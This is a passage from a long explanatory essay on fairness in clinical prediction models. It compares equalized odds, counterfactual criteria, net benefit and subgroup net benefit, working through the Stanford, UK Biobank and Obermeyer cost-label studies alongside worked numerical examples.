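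This weakens the idea that a woman whose heart attack the policy missed must have faced a greater risk of error because she was a woman. Even if the FNR is higher for women, her sex may have made no difference to how the policy treated her. This doesn't refute equal benefit, because that criterion compares how groups fare and doesn't depend on whether anyone would gain by switching groups.

A patient's prospects under a policy also depend on what she knows. Before her appointment, she knows her group but not her risk estimate, so the group's average utility describes her prospects. Once she has an estimate, her prospects depend on how often people with that estimate have heart attacks. Error rates describe the prospects of someone who already knows whether she will have a heart attack, and who therefore doesn't need a risk model. Equalized odds is therefore easier to defend as a way to examine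 a policy afterwards, once outcomes are known, than as a description of what patients could fairly expect beforehand.

### An individual version and its test on hospital records

Equalized odds also compares only averages. A policy could have a high FNR for young women and a low one for older women, and still have the same FNR for women overall as for men. Pfohl and colleagues wanted a criterion that applied to each patient, and started from counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires the model to make the same prediction for a patient as for the person that patient would have been in another group.

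Counterfactual fairness can rule out useful predictions. If a man will have a heart attack but would not have had one as a woman, a good model should give the two versions of him different estimates. Individual equalized counterfactual odds therefore requires matching predictions only where the outcomes also match, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes it as combining counterfactual fairness with equalized odds. In simplified notation, for a patient in group a and any other group a′:

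P(Ŷ(a) | x, A = a, Y(a) = y) = P(Ŷ(a′) | x, A = a, Y(a′) = y)

Here x is the patient's actual record, and Ŷ(a′) and Y(a′) are the prediction and the outcome the patient would have had in group a′. The equality must hold for both values of y. Like equalized odds, the criterion does not count any utility lost because belonging to one group makes the outcome itself more likely.

To test the idea, Pfohl and colleagues used the records of 129,633 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford from 2010 onwards. Their models used information available by midnight on the day of admission to predict whether patients would die in hospital (2.3% did) or stay at least seven days (20.1% did). They repeated the analysis for groups defined by race or ethnicity, sex and age.

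Since nobody has records of the same patient in two groups, the researchers had to generate the hypothetical patients. They trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the record from them. The training discouraged these numbers from carrying information about the patient's group. To produce a hypothetical version of a patient, including an outcome, the researchers kept the patient's numbers and changed only the group label. They then trained prediction models with a penalty for giving different predictions to two versions of a patient when both versions had the same outcome, and varied the weight of the penalty.

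The table gives AUCs for predicting death. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| New method, no penalty | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.869 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.829 |
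| Penalty weight 0.1 | 0.820 | 0.871 | 0.823 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.822 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

For race, the AUC fell from 0.893 to 0.80 under the strongest penalties, while the differences between paired predictions almost disappeared. More than a third of that fall came with the change of method, before any penalty was applied. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of accuracy, fell from 0.267 to 0.193, and that entire fall came with the change of method. The AUC for predicting long stays barely changed, from 0.851 for the ordinary model to between 0.843 and 0.845 for all the models adjusted for race.

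The loss of accuracy also varied by group. Under the strongest penalty for race, the AUC for predicting death fell from 0.869 to 0.768 among white patients, but only from 0.899 to 0.890 among black patients. The figures for black patients are very uncertain, because the test set would have included only about ten black patients who died.

Without the penalty, the models predicted a higher chance of a long stay for black patients than for their hypothetical counterparts in other groups with the same outcome. The penalty greatly reduced these differences. But Pfohl and colleagues measured only predictions in this experiment, not utilities. They did not specify what the hospital would do for patients with high estimates, or put values on the two kinds of error. The AUC is no substitute for a measure of utility, since a model may get worse at ranking patients far from the treatment threshold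 without changing anyone's treatment. The experiment is best read as an early demonstration that the penalty can bring paired predictions much closer together, sometimes with a considerable loss of accuracy.

Even that agreement depends on the causal model being right, which the records cannot establish. Suppose that half of men and half of women have some outcome. If their sex had been different, every patient might have had the same outcome, or every patient might have had the opposite one. Both possibilities fit the records equally well. The criterion only compares patients with their counterparts when their outcomes match, so it would apply to every patient in the first case and to none in the second. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy the criterion according to their autoencoder and still be unfair if the real causes of illness differ from those assumed in the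 autoencoder.

Later work on clinical models has been more cautious. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for checking risk models for unfairness, uses a simpler test on synthetic data, where its developers know which variables stand in for group membership because they put them there. They warn against reading the results as causal effects in real patients. *FairLogue* (2026), a software toolkit, estimates how error rates would differ if patients were randomly assigned to other combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, while their treatment and other recorded characteristics stayed the same. Holding the record fixed avoids guessing how it would have changed, but it leaves out any effect that race or sex had on the record.

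## What benefit is measured against: perfect prediction, no treatment or good health

In equation 2, Pfohl and colleagues measure benefit by how far a policy falls short of perfect prediction. When doctors talk about the benefit of a treatment, they usually mean how much better off patients are than they would have been without it. People who study health inequality are often concerned instead with how healthy each group ends up, regardless of what a particular policy contributed.

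A policy can be equal by one of these standards and unequal by another. If a hospital treats nobody, every group's gain compared with no treatment is zero, so the gains are equal. But if 20% of group A and 10% of group B have the condition, A would have 200 untreated cases per 1,000 people and B would have 100. The groups would be unequal in health and in how far they were from what perfect prediction could achieve.

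Rajkomar and colleagues use "benefit" in more than one sense. Their definition of equal benefit, that groups should benefit similarly from a model, describes a gain. In their glossary, they call for "equal patient outcomes across groups", which describes each group's level of health. Elsewhere they ask whether a model would reduce disparities compared with not using one, which requires knowing the level of health both with and without the model.

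Definitions of health equity usually refer to the level of health people reach. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* defines health equity as everyone attaining their full potential for health and well-being. Its example is two people born with different health needs who end up equally healthy.

### Deriving net benefit from four utilities

All of these comparisons can start from the same four numbers, the utilities of a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative. Call them u(TP), u(FP), u(FN) and u(TN). In the example of groups A and B, they are 1, 0.8, 0 and 1. If TP, FP, FN and TN are the shares of a group with each result, the group's average utility is:

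U = u(TP)·TP + u(FP)·FP + u(FN)·FN + u(TN)·TN

At the best threshold, t*, a patient does equally well on average with or without treatment:

t*·u(TP) + (1 − t*)·u(FP) = t*·u(FN) + (1 − t*)·u(TN)

Rearranging this gives:

t*/(1 − t*) = [u(TN) − u(FP)] / [u(TP) − u(FN)]

The numerator is the harm of treating someone who did not need treatment, and the denominator is the benefit of treating someone who did. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) calls these the loss and the profit. In the example they are 0.2 and 1, so t* is one sixth, or about 17%.

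Everyone with the outcome is either a true positive or a false negative, so FN = π − TP. In the same way, TN = 1 − π − FP. Substituting both into the formula for U and collecting terms gives:

U = u(TN) − [u(TN) − u(FN)]·π + [u(TP) − u(FN)]·(TP − [t*/(1 − t*)]·FP)

The expression in the final round brackets is the net benefit:

NB = TP − [t*/(1 − t*)]·FP

Per 1,000 people, group A has 140 true positives and 160 false positives, so its net benefit is 0.140 − 0.2 × 0.160 = 0.108. Group B has 70 true positives and 180 false positives, so its net benefit is 0.070 − 0.2 × 0.180 = 0.034. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so for group A the policy does as much good as correctly treating 108 people per 1,000 and treating nobody unnecessarily.

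Net benefit is the central quantity in decision curve analysis, a method introduced in 2006 for evaluating prediction models. Patients and doctors disagree about how bad unnecessary treatment is, so researchers plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) says many readers still find the plots confusing and suggests labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference".

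*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model has positive net benefit, meaning it does better than treating no one, when the outcome rate among the people it selects is above the threshold. That rate is the PPV, which is 47% in group A and 28% in group B. Both are above the 17% threshold, so both groups gain. The model also does better than treating everyone if the outcome rate among the people it leaves out is below the threshold. That rate is 9% in group A and 4% in group B, so both groups meet this condition too.

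### The missing prevalence term

Net benefit omits two terms that appear in the formula for U. The first, u(TN), is the same for everybody. The second, [u(TN) − u(FN)]·π, is the utility the group would lose to the disease if nobody were treated.

Leaving out the prevalence term does not affect the choice between models for the same patients. If one model has a net benefit of 0.108 in group A and another has 0.100, the first is better, and subtracting the same amount from both scores would not change that. Decision curve analysis was designed for this kind of choice.

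However, the omitted term varies between groups. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (*Epidemiology*, 2025), Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues identify this as the reason ordinary net benefit is inadequate for comparing groups. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it does more harm to a group with more disease. A 2024 preprint of the paper contains the full derivation of their alternative.

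Net benefit also has a different maximum in each group. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the maximum is π, which only perfect prediction achieves, so it is 0.2 in group A and 0.1 in group B. Treatment really can do more good in group A, but the different maximums make a low score hard to interpret. Group B might score 0.034 because the model predicts badly or because few of its members need treatment.

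Measuring benefit against a policy of treating no one is a choice. Rousson and Zumbrunn see no obvious reason to count only the people who receive treatment, and define a companion measure that is zero when everyone is treated. Treating everyone would have a net benefit of 0.04 in group A and −0.08 in group B, where more people would take the drug unnecessarily. Compared with that policy, the model improves net benefit by 0.068 in group A and 0.114 in group B. Group B now gains more, solely because the baseline has changed.

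Most hospitals treated some patients before they had a model, so the gain from introducing one usually differs from both of these figures. Suppose that doctors relying on their own judgement had correctly treated 120 people per 1,000 in group A and 40 in group B, with as many unnecessary treatments as under the model. The net benefit of their decisions would have been 0.088 in group A and 0.004 in group B. Introducing the model would then add 0.020 in group A and 0.030 in group B. To judge whether groups "benefit similarly from a model", as Rajkomar and colleagues put it, we need to know how doctors treated each group before.

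### Subgroup net benefit

Fairness researchers had used net benefit before, including in a study of statins by Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues say that work concentrated on finding the best predictions for each group separately. They put the prevalence term back to compare benefit between groups.

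They set the utility of a true negative at 1 and that of a false negative at 0, so the unit is the difference between staying free of the disease and having it untreated. The formula for U then becomes the subgroup net benefit:

sNB = 1 − π + λ·NB

The term 1 − π is the share of the group free of the outcome, and it is also the group's average utility before anyone has treatment. The policy adds λ·NB. Here λ is treatment effectiveness, the share of the harm of an untreated case that treatment removes:

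λ = [u(TP) − u(FN)] / [u(TN) − u(FN)]

If λ is 1, a true positive ends up as well off as someone who was never going to be ill. If λ is 0, treatment does nothing for people with the outcome.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest estimating λ from a trial's relative risk reduction, which is the proportion by which treatment lowers the risk of a bad event. For a preventive treatment, the event can be the disease itself. If 10% of untreated people and 6% of treated people develop it, the relative risk reduction is 40% and λ is 0.4. Using this figure as λ assumes that treatment reduces the other harms of the disease by about the same proportion, on average.

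Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, object that net benefit, including this version, adds gains and harms linearly and so can't represent preferences such as risk aversion. They prefer a decision tree, which assigns a separate utility to the result of each sequence of tests and treatments. The objection is strongest when someone estimates λ from a relative risk reduction alone. The four utilities can take any values, including values that reflect a patient's risk aversion, but they can't distinguish a false positive with a mild side effect from one with a serious side effect.

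Another difficulty is that λ and t* are connected. The formula for t* implies that an unnecessary treatment does λ·t*/(1 − t*) times as much harm as an untreated case. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 while keeping t* at 17% therefore also halves this ratio, from 0.2 to 0.1. That would suit a drug that is half as effective and has half the side effects.

If the less effective drug has the same side effects as before, the harm stays at 0.2 and t* rises to about 29%. If the hospital keeps treating the same people, net benefit falls to 0.076 in group A and −0.002 in group B. Treatment then does slightly more harm than good in group B, because only 28% of the people treated there would have had the outcome. Anyone who varies λ to test its effect should therefore check whether the threshold still makes sense.

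A population's net benefit is the average of its subgroups' net benefits, weighted by their size, so raising it in one group without lowering it in another also raises it for the population. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues conclude that, when resources are not limited, doing the most good overall does not conflict with doing the most for the worst-off group. In that case, a hospital can use whichever model works best for each group.

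### The 2019 formula as a special case

The utility formula of Pfohl and colleagues turns out to be subgroup net benefit with λ set to 1. The following algebra is not in either paper. In the 2019 formula, a group's average utility is 1 − α₀·FP − α₁·FN, where FP and FN are shares of the group. Setting α₁ to 1 makes an untreated case the unit of harm, and α₀ is then t*/(1 − t*). Since FN = π − TP:

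EU = 1 − [t*/(1 − t*)]·FP − (π − TP) = 1 − π + NB

This is sNB with λ = 1. It gives 1 − 0.2 + 0.108 = 0.908 for group A and 1 − 0.1 + 0.034 = 0.934 for group B. These are the same averages we found earlier by counting errors. With t* fixed, other values of α₁ only rescale the gap between the groups.

The 2019 formula gives true positives and true negatives the same utility, so it assumes that treatment fully restores the health of every patient whom the model correctly flags as high-risk. This is a reasonable approximation for an infection that antibiotics cure, but a poor one for statins, which prevent fewer than half of heart attacks and strokes.

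The assumption matters most when prediction is very good. A perfect model has no false positives and treats everyone with the outcome, so its net benefit is π. The group's utility is then:

sNB = 1 − π + λπ = 1 − (1 − λ)π

With λ at 1, every group reaches 1 and there is no gap. With λ at 0.5, group A reaches 0.90 and group B 0.95. This gap of 0.05 is due to disease that the treatment can't prevent, so improving the model wouldn't remove it. Closing it would take a better treatment for both groups, or fewer cases in group A to begin with.

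This also shows that defining health equity as everyone attaining their full potential is ambiguous. If a group's potential is the best it could do with existing treatments, a perfect model lets both groups reach it, at 0.90 and 0.95. If equity requires the groups to be equally healthy, as in the example from the scoping review, even a perfect model does not achieve equity.

### Which group does the policy favour?

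The table compares groups A and B under the original policy, which has the same error rates in both. The threshold t* is 17% throughout.

| Measure | Group A (π = 0.2) | Group B (π = 0.1) | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over treating no one (net benefit) | 0.108 | 0.034 | A |
| The same gain per case (standardised net benefit) | 0.54 | 0.34 | A |
| Gain over treating everyone | 0.068 | 0.114 | B |
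| Shortfall from perfect prediction, with λ = 1 | 0.092 | 0.066 | B |
| Level reached (subgroup net benefit), with λ = 0.5 | 0.854 | 0.917 | B |

Compared with no treatment, the policy helps group A more than group B, yet group A still loses more to prediction errors and ends up in worse health. A claim that a policy gives unequal benefit therefore means little unless it states what the benefit is measured against.

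Standardised net benefit, in the second row, is net benefit divided by prevalence, so a perfect model scores 1 in every group. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing it between groups as a measure of fairness. The standardised form comes from *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016).

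Dividing by prevalence gives both groups the same maximum, but it doesn't remove the effect of prevalence. Written in terms of error rates, standardised net benefit is:

NB/π = (1 − FNR) − [t*/(1 − t*)]·FPR·(1 − π)/π

The last factor, (1 − π)/π, is the number of people without the outcome for each person with it, which is four in group A and nine in group B. With the same error rates, group B has more than twice as many false positives per case, which lowers its score. Whenever error rates are equal and the policy has any false positives, the group where the outcome is more common will have the higher standardised net benefit.

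Prevalence also complicates the results of Naderalvojoud and colleagues. They tested a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be taking opioids months later, on the records of 397,150 US Veterans Health Administration patients. The model was useful only above a threshold of about 50% for patients who had taken opioids in the year before surgery, compared with about 20% in the general cohort. They present this as evidence of unequal clinical utility.

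Some of this difference would appear with any model. Treating everyone has a positive net benefit at every threshold below the group's prevalence, so in a group where about half of patients have the outcome, treating everyone is already a strong alternative to using a model at low thresholds. The researchers also found that the model was less accurate for patients with earlier opioid use, so prevalence probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

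The measures also require different changes to reach equality. To equalize standardised net benefit by improving predictions only for group B, developers would have to reduce its missed cases from 30 to 10 per 1,000 without changing its FPR. To equalize the shortfall, they would have to reduce group A's missed cases from 60 to 34 per 1,000, as calculated earlier. Both reductions are difficult but possible.

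Better prediction for group B cannot make net benefit equal, because group A's net benefit is 0.108 and even a perfect model would bring group B only to 0.100. The same is true of the level of health when λ is 0.5, because perfect prediction would raise group A only to 0.900, still below group B's 0.917. In both cases, unless something other than prediction changed, the groups could become equal only if the group that is better off by that measure did worse.

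To see whether a model's mistakes fall more heavily on one group, a hospital should look at the shortfall. To see whether a new programme will widen or narrow an existing health gap, it needs each group's level of health before and after the programme. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend the second comparison and tried it on a diabetes prevention programme.

### Diabetes prevention in UK Biobank

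The researchers used records from UK Biobank, a British health research database, to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. They studied 477,558 people aged 40 to 70, about 94% of whom were white. Diabetes was more common in the smaller groups, developing in 6.2% of Asian participants, 4.3% of Black participants and 3.2% of those in other ethnic groups, compared with 2.0% of white participants.

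The researchers analysed a scenario in which doctors would refer people at high risk to a programme that helps them change their diet and exercise more. They set t* at 15%, based on how British doctors use an existing diabetes risk score. They set λ at 0.58, the relative risk reduction in a trial of one such programme.

The paper compared three models, all using logistic regression, a standard method that combines a patient's characteristics into a probability. One model did not use ethnicity and another did. The third was a set of models, one for each ethnic group, that also learned from people in other groups with similar characteristics. The paper also applied the method to neighbourhood deprivation in a lung cancer screening study, including cases where the number of scans was limited.

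The table gives the results for the single model that used ethnicity, as the number of people free of diabetes per 10,000. The last two columns are calculated from the reported levels. The maximum gain is the gain from a perfect model with the same programme, which is 0.58 times the number of cases.

| Group | No programme | With the model | Gain | Share of maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 | 15% |
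| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 | 10% |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 | 6% |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 | 6% |

If equal benefit means an equal gain over no treatment, the policy fails badly, since Asian participants gained almost eight times as much per person as white participants. But the group that gained most had started with the worst health, so the unequal gains narrowed the gap between Asian and white participants by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66), from 421 to 373, whereas equal gains would have left it at 421.

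The groups also differed in how far they fell short of the benefit from perfect prediction. A perfect model could have added about 360 per 10,000 for Asian participants and 115 for white participants. After the actual gains, the Asian group was still about 305 short of its maximum and the white group about 108 short. The Asian group gained the most, lost the most to prediction errors, and remained the least healthy.

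Without ethnicity as a predictor, the model underestimated risk for Asian participants and missed more of those who would develop diabetes. Their subgroup net benefit was 32 lower than with the model that used ethnicity (95% confidence interval 16 to 49), so more than half of their gain depended on including it. The separate models for each group did about as well as the single model with ethnicity, and more flexible machine-learning versions gave similar results.

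The researchers also considered referring a random 5% of people. This too narrowed the gap between Asian and white participants, but only by making both groups worse off, because most of the people referred would never have developed diabetes. A smaller gap is therefore not enough to show that a policy is good, and researchers also have to report the level of benefit in each group.

These results are calculated from past records, and no one in the study joined a prevention programme because of the model. The size of the gains also depends on the values chosen for λ and t*. A λ of 0.58 and a threshold of 15% imply that an unnecessary referral does about a tenth as much harm as a case of diabetes. That seems high for advice on diet and exercise, unless it includes the cost of places on the programme. If the true harm is smaller, doctors should refer people at lower risk, and the gains in every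 group could be larger.

The researchers also used the same λ for every ethnic group, although their formula allows it to vary. If the programme worked less well for Asian participants than for white participants, the policy would narrow the gap by less than 48, even with the same predictions. If the programme worked equally well for everyone and the model were perfect, Asian participants would reach about 9,740 and white participants about 9,916, leaving a gap of around 177, more than 40% of the original.

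## The assumptions that link accurate prediction to patient benefit

Error rates compare predictions with recorded outcomes. They leave out what treatment patients received and how much it helped them. A hospital that takes equal error rates as evidence of equal benefit therefore relies on further assumptions about its records, its doctors and its treatments. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

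1. The recorded outcome measures the same thing in every group.
2. The prediction settles the action, so everyone at or above the threshold gets the treatment and nobody else does.
3. Treatment helps people with the outcome, by the same amount in each group.
4. Each type of error costs the same in every group and for every patient.
5. Treating one patient does not use up another patient's treatment.
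6. Past outcomes do not merely reflect past care.

So if two groups have the same FPR and the same FNR, the policy gives them equal benefit, both among people who will have the outcome and among people who will not.

Hospitals calculate error rates from old records. Those rates describe the mistakes that matter to future patients only if the recorded outcome means the same thing in every group and doesn't merely reflect how doctors used to treat people. The remaining premises connect the prediction to a treatment, and the treatment to a change in utility. If any of the six premises is false, equal error rates are no longer a reason to think two groups benefit equally, though they still might, because departures from the premises can offset each other.

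### Biased outcome labels

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a label that meant different things for Black and white patients. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, these algorithms cover about 200 million people a year. The algorithm they studied did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

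The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection into the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

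Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases may all have reduced the care Black patients received. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill they were. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

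The cardiac catheterization case that Rajkomar and colleagues describe has the same structure, and a hypothetical example shows how error rates can hide the problem. Suppose that 100 white men and 100 African American women with chest pain need the procedure, but doctors referred only 80 of the men and 50 of the women for it. A model trained on those decisions selects 70% of the referred patients in each group (56 men and 35 women) and none of the patients doctors overlooked. Its FNR is 30% for both groups when measured against the referral records, but 44% for the men and 65% for the women when measured against need.

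Rajkomar and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for African American women until the model activates the catheterization team equally often for both groups. They acknowledge that this might not equalize outcomes. The lower threshold could send more women for a procedure they do not need, and doctors already reluctant to refer women might dismiss the extra alerts.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest changing what the model predicts. They trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and examined which patients scored in the top 3%.

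| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The middle columns show what percentage of all patients' costs and conditions the selected patients accounted for. Changing the label changed these figures modestly but almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which had confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting an index that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

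This is good evidence that developers can repair a bad label once someone has found a better one, but finding one can be difficult. A count of chronic conditions also depends on doctors having diagnosed them, so it may understate illness among people who see doctors less often. Laboratory results are less affected by this problem, but they exist only for patients who were tested. In the catheterization case, the best label would be whether the patient's arteries were blocked, which the hospital knows mainly for the patients it sent for the procedure.

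### Doctors' responses to predictions

Most clinical models give advice that a doctor may not follow. Rajkomar and colleagues describe how doctors may trust a model too much and act on its mistakes (automation bias) or learn to ignore its alerts (dismissal bias). Either tendency can lead to unequal treatment even when error rates are equal. If a model finds 70 of the 100 people with the outcome in each of two groups, but doctors act on 90% of those alerts in one group and 60% in the other, they will treat 63 people in the first group and 42 in the second.

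Equal error rates can even encourage this. In the example of groups A and B, alerts for group B are wrong more often because the disease is rarer in that group, so a doctor may start to take them less seriously.

Experiments have shown that clinicians can trust AI too much. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made the system look reliable by giving only correct suggestions for the first ten images, then gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the next 40. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often such errors happen in practice.

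Other experiments have found less deference. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly trusted their own judgement and relied little on AI advice. The effect of a model's errors therefore depends on who uses it, and hospitals that serve different groups of patients may have different staff.

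Even a model that is equally accurate for everyone can help doctors more with one group of patients than with another. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. The doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, then saw a suggestion from a model that was equally accurate on light and dark skin, and decided whether to add it to their list of possible diagnoses. Without help, both kinds of doctor were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The suggestions improved the accuracy of both by more than 33%, but widened the gap among the primary care doctors. The result may not carry over to risk scores, because the task was diagnosis from an image.

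Doctors might also compensate for a model's weakness in one group by being more vigilant with those patients, as Rajkomar and colleagues suggest. Groups could then benefit equally even if the model were less accurate for one of them. In the care management programme, doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients whom the algorithm flagged, but they corrected very little of the bias, if any. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

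Doctors may be unable to compensate for a model's flaw if they don't know about it, but telling them more about the model does not necessarily help. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations of its output did not fully prevent this.

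A hospital can avoid assuming that the model's predictions determine who gets treated if it compares the share of people with the outcome who went untreated in each group, rather than the false negative rate. This share reflects both ignored alerts and cases in which a doctor noticed what the model had missed. But the hospital can calculate it only after putting the model into use, or at least running a realistic simulation with its own staff.

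### Differences in treatment effect

Finding patients who will become ill is useful only to the extent that treatment helps them. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people who would have a heart attack or stroke without treatment, and a model finds 70 of them in each group. The false negative rate is then 30% in both groups. If treatment prevents 40% of events among the patients found in one group and 20% in the other, it prevents 28 events in the first group and 14 in the second.

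Improving the model can't close this gap. To prevent 28 events in the group where treatment works less well, the model would have to identify 140 people, but there are only 100. Even if it identified all of them, treatment would prevent only 20 events. The difference comes entirely from treatment effectiveness, λ, which error rates don't measure.

Rajkomar and colleagues write that equal performance may not lead to equal outcomes, partly because a treatment may be less effective for a disadvantaged group. This can happen when the group's members respond differently to a drug and researchers have done too little work on such differences. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, add that clinical trials include too few women, elderly people and members of ethnic minorities.

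Estimates of a drug's effect in a small group are very uncertain. Suppose a trial includes 2,000 people from a minority group, half of whom take the drug, and that 10% of the untreated and 6% of the treated have an event. The estimated relative reduction is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 56%. The trial would be strong evidence that the drug works in this group, but it couldn't rule out an effect half as large as the estimate.

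Treatment effects can also vary among patients in the same group. A risk model predicts which patients will do badly, and they may not be the ones treatment helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems run care management programmes on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. Finding the patients who would benefit the most requires estimating the programme's effect on each patient, which is harder than predicting illness.

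For many preventive treatments, risk is a reasonable guide to benefit. If a statin prevents 40% of events at every level of risk, ranking patients by risk also ranks them by benefit. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives cholesterol-lowering drugs as an example of a treatment that should help everyone somewhat but high-risk patients more.

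This supports using risk to choose among patients, but it doesn't establish that 40% is the right figure for both men and women, or for every ethnic group. Where trials have reported results by group, a hospital can use a separate λ for each group when it calculates benefit. Otherwise, it can at least calculate how large a difference in λ between groups would change its conclusion. In the example above, any difference makes the number of events prevented unequal.

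### Unequal costs and differing preferences

Equalized odds can be derived from equal benefit under a slightly weaker assumption than the fourth premise. Some patients may hate taking an unnecessary statin and others may not mind, as long as the average burden among those who take one is the same in every group.

Suppose that some people find treatment more burdensome than others do. In the statin example at the beginning, ten years of tablets counted as a loss of 0.03 per person, and the policy treated 250 people in every 1,000 and prevented 28 events. If some people put the loss at 0.06 instead, and they make up 20% of those treated in one group and 50% in another, the total burden per 1,000 is 9 in the first group and 11.25 in the second. The net gains are then 19 and 16.75, even though the error rates and the number of events prevented are identical. This gap is much smaller than the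 one produced by halving the effect of treatment, but it would grow if the treatment were more burdensome than a daily tablet.

Circumstances can have the same effect as preferences. Obermeyer and colleagues list work and child care among the things that keep poorer patients from seeing a doctor. These also make an unnecessary appointment a greater burden, for example for someone who loses a day's pay to attend it. If one group has more such patients, a false positive burdens that group more on average.

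The usual medical answer is to let patients decide. For someone who puts the burden of a statin at 0.06, the drug is worth taking only if their risk is at least 15%, so at a risk of 12% they have good reason to refuse it. If everyone in this position refuses, nobody takes a statin that is bad for them by their own standards. But the prediction then no longer determines treatment, because two patients with the same estimated risk may be treated differently.

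Refusals also make treatment rates harder to interpret. One group may use statins less because its members dislike tablets, which does not suggest that the policy has failed them. They may also distrust their doctors or have had the benefits explained badly. Rajkomar and colleagues use the term "informed mistrust" for such distrust among people from groups that medicine has historically exploited. These people avoid care that uses a model, or withhold information from their doctors. A patient who refuses treatment for that reason may be worse off, and error rates would not reflect this.

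### Limited places

One person's statin prescription rarely prevents another person from getting one. Care management places are more limited, and the hospital studied by Obermeyer and colleagues automatically selected only patients with scores in the top 3%. If the number of places is fixed, each patient the hospital adds displaces another. The simulation raised the Black share of the programme to 46.5% by removing healthier white patients.

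When treatment is scarce, some of the people selected for it go untreated. Suppose the policy selects 300 of the 1,000 people in group A and 250 of the 1,000 in group B, but the hospital has only 275 places for these 550 people. If it holds a lottery, half of those selected in each group get a place, and 35% of the people with the outcome get treatment in both groups. Equal error rates then still lead to equal treatment rates, though lower ones than if everyone selected were treated.

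If the hospital instead gives places to whoever replies first, and people in group B find it easier to take a call during working hours, group B might get 200 places and group A 75. The model's error rates stay the same, but if the people who reply are typical of those selected, treatment reaches 56 of the 100 people with the outcome in group B and only 35 of the 200 in group A.

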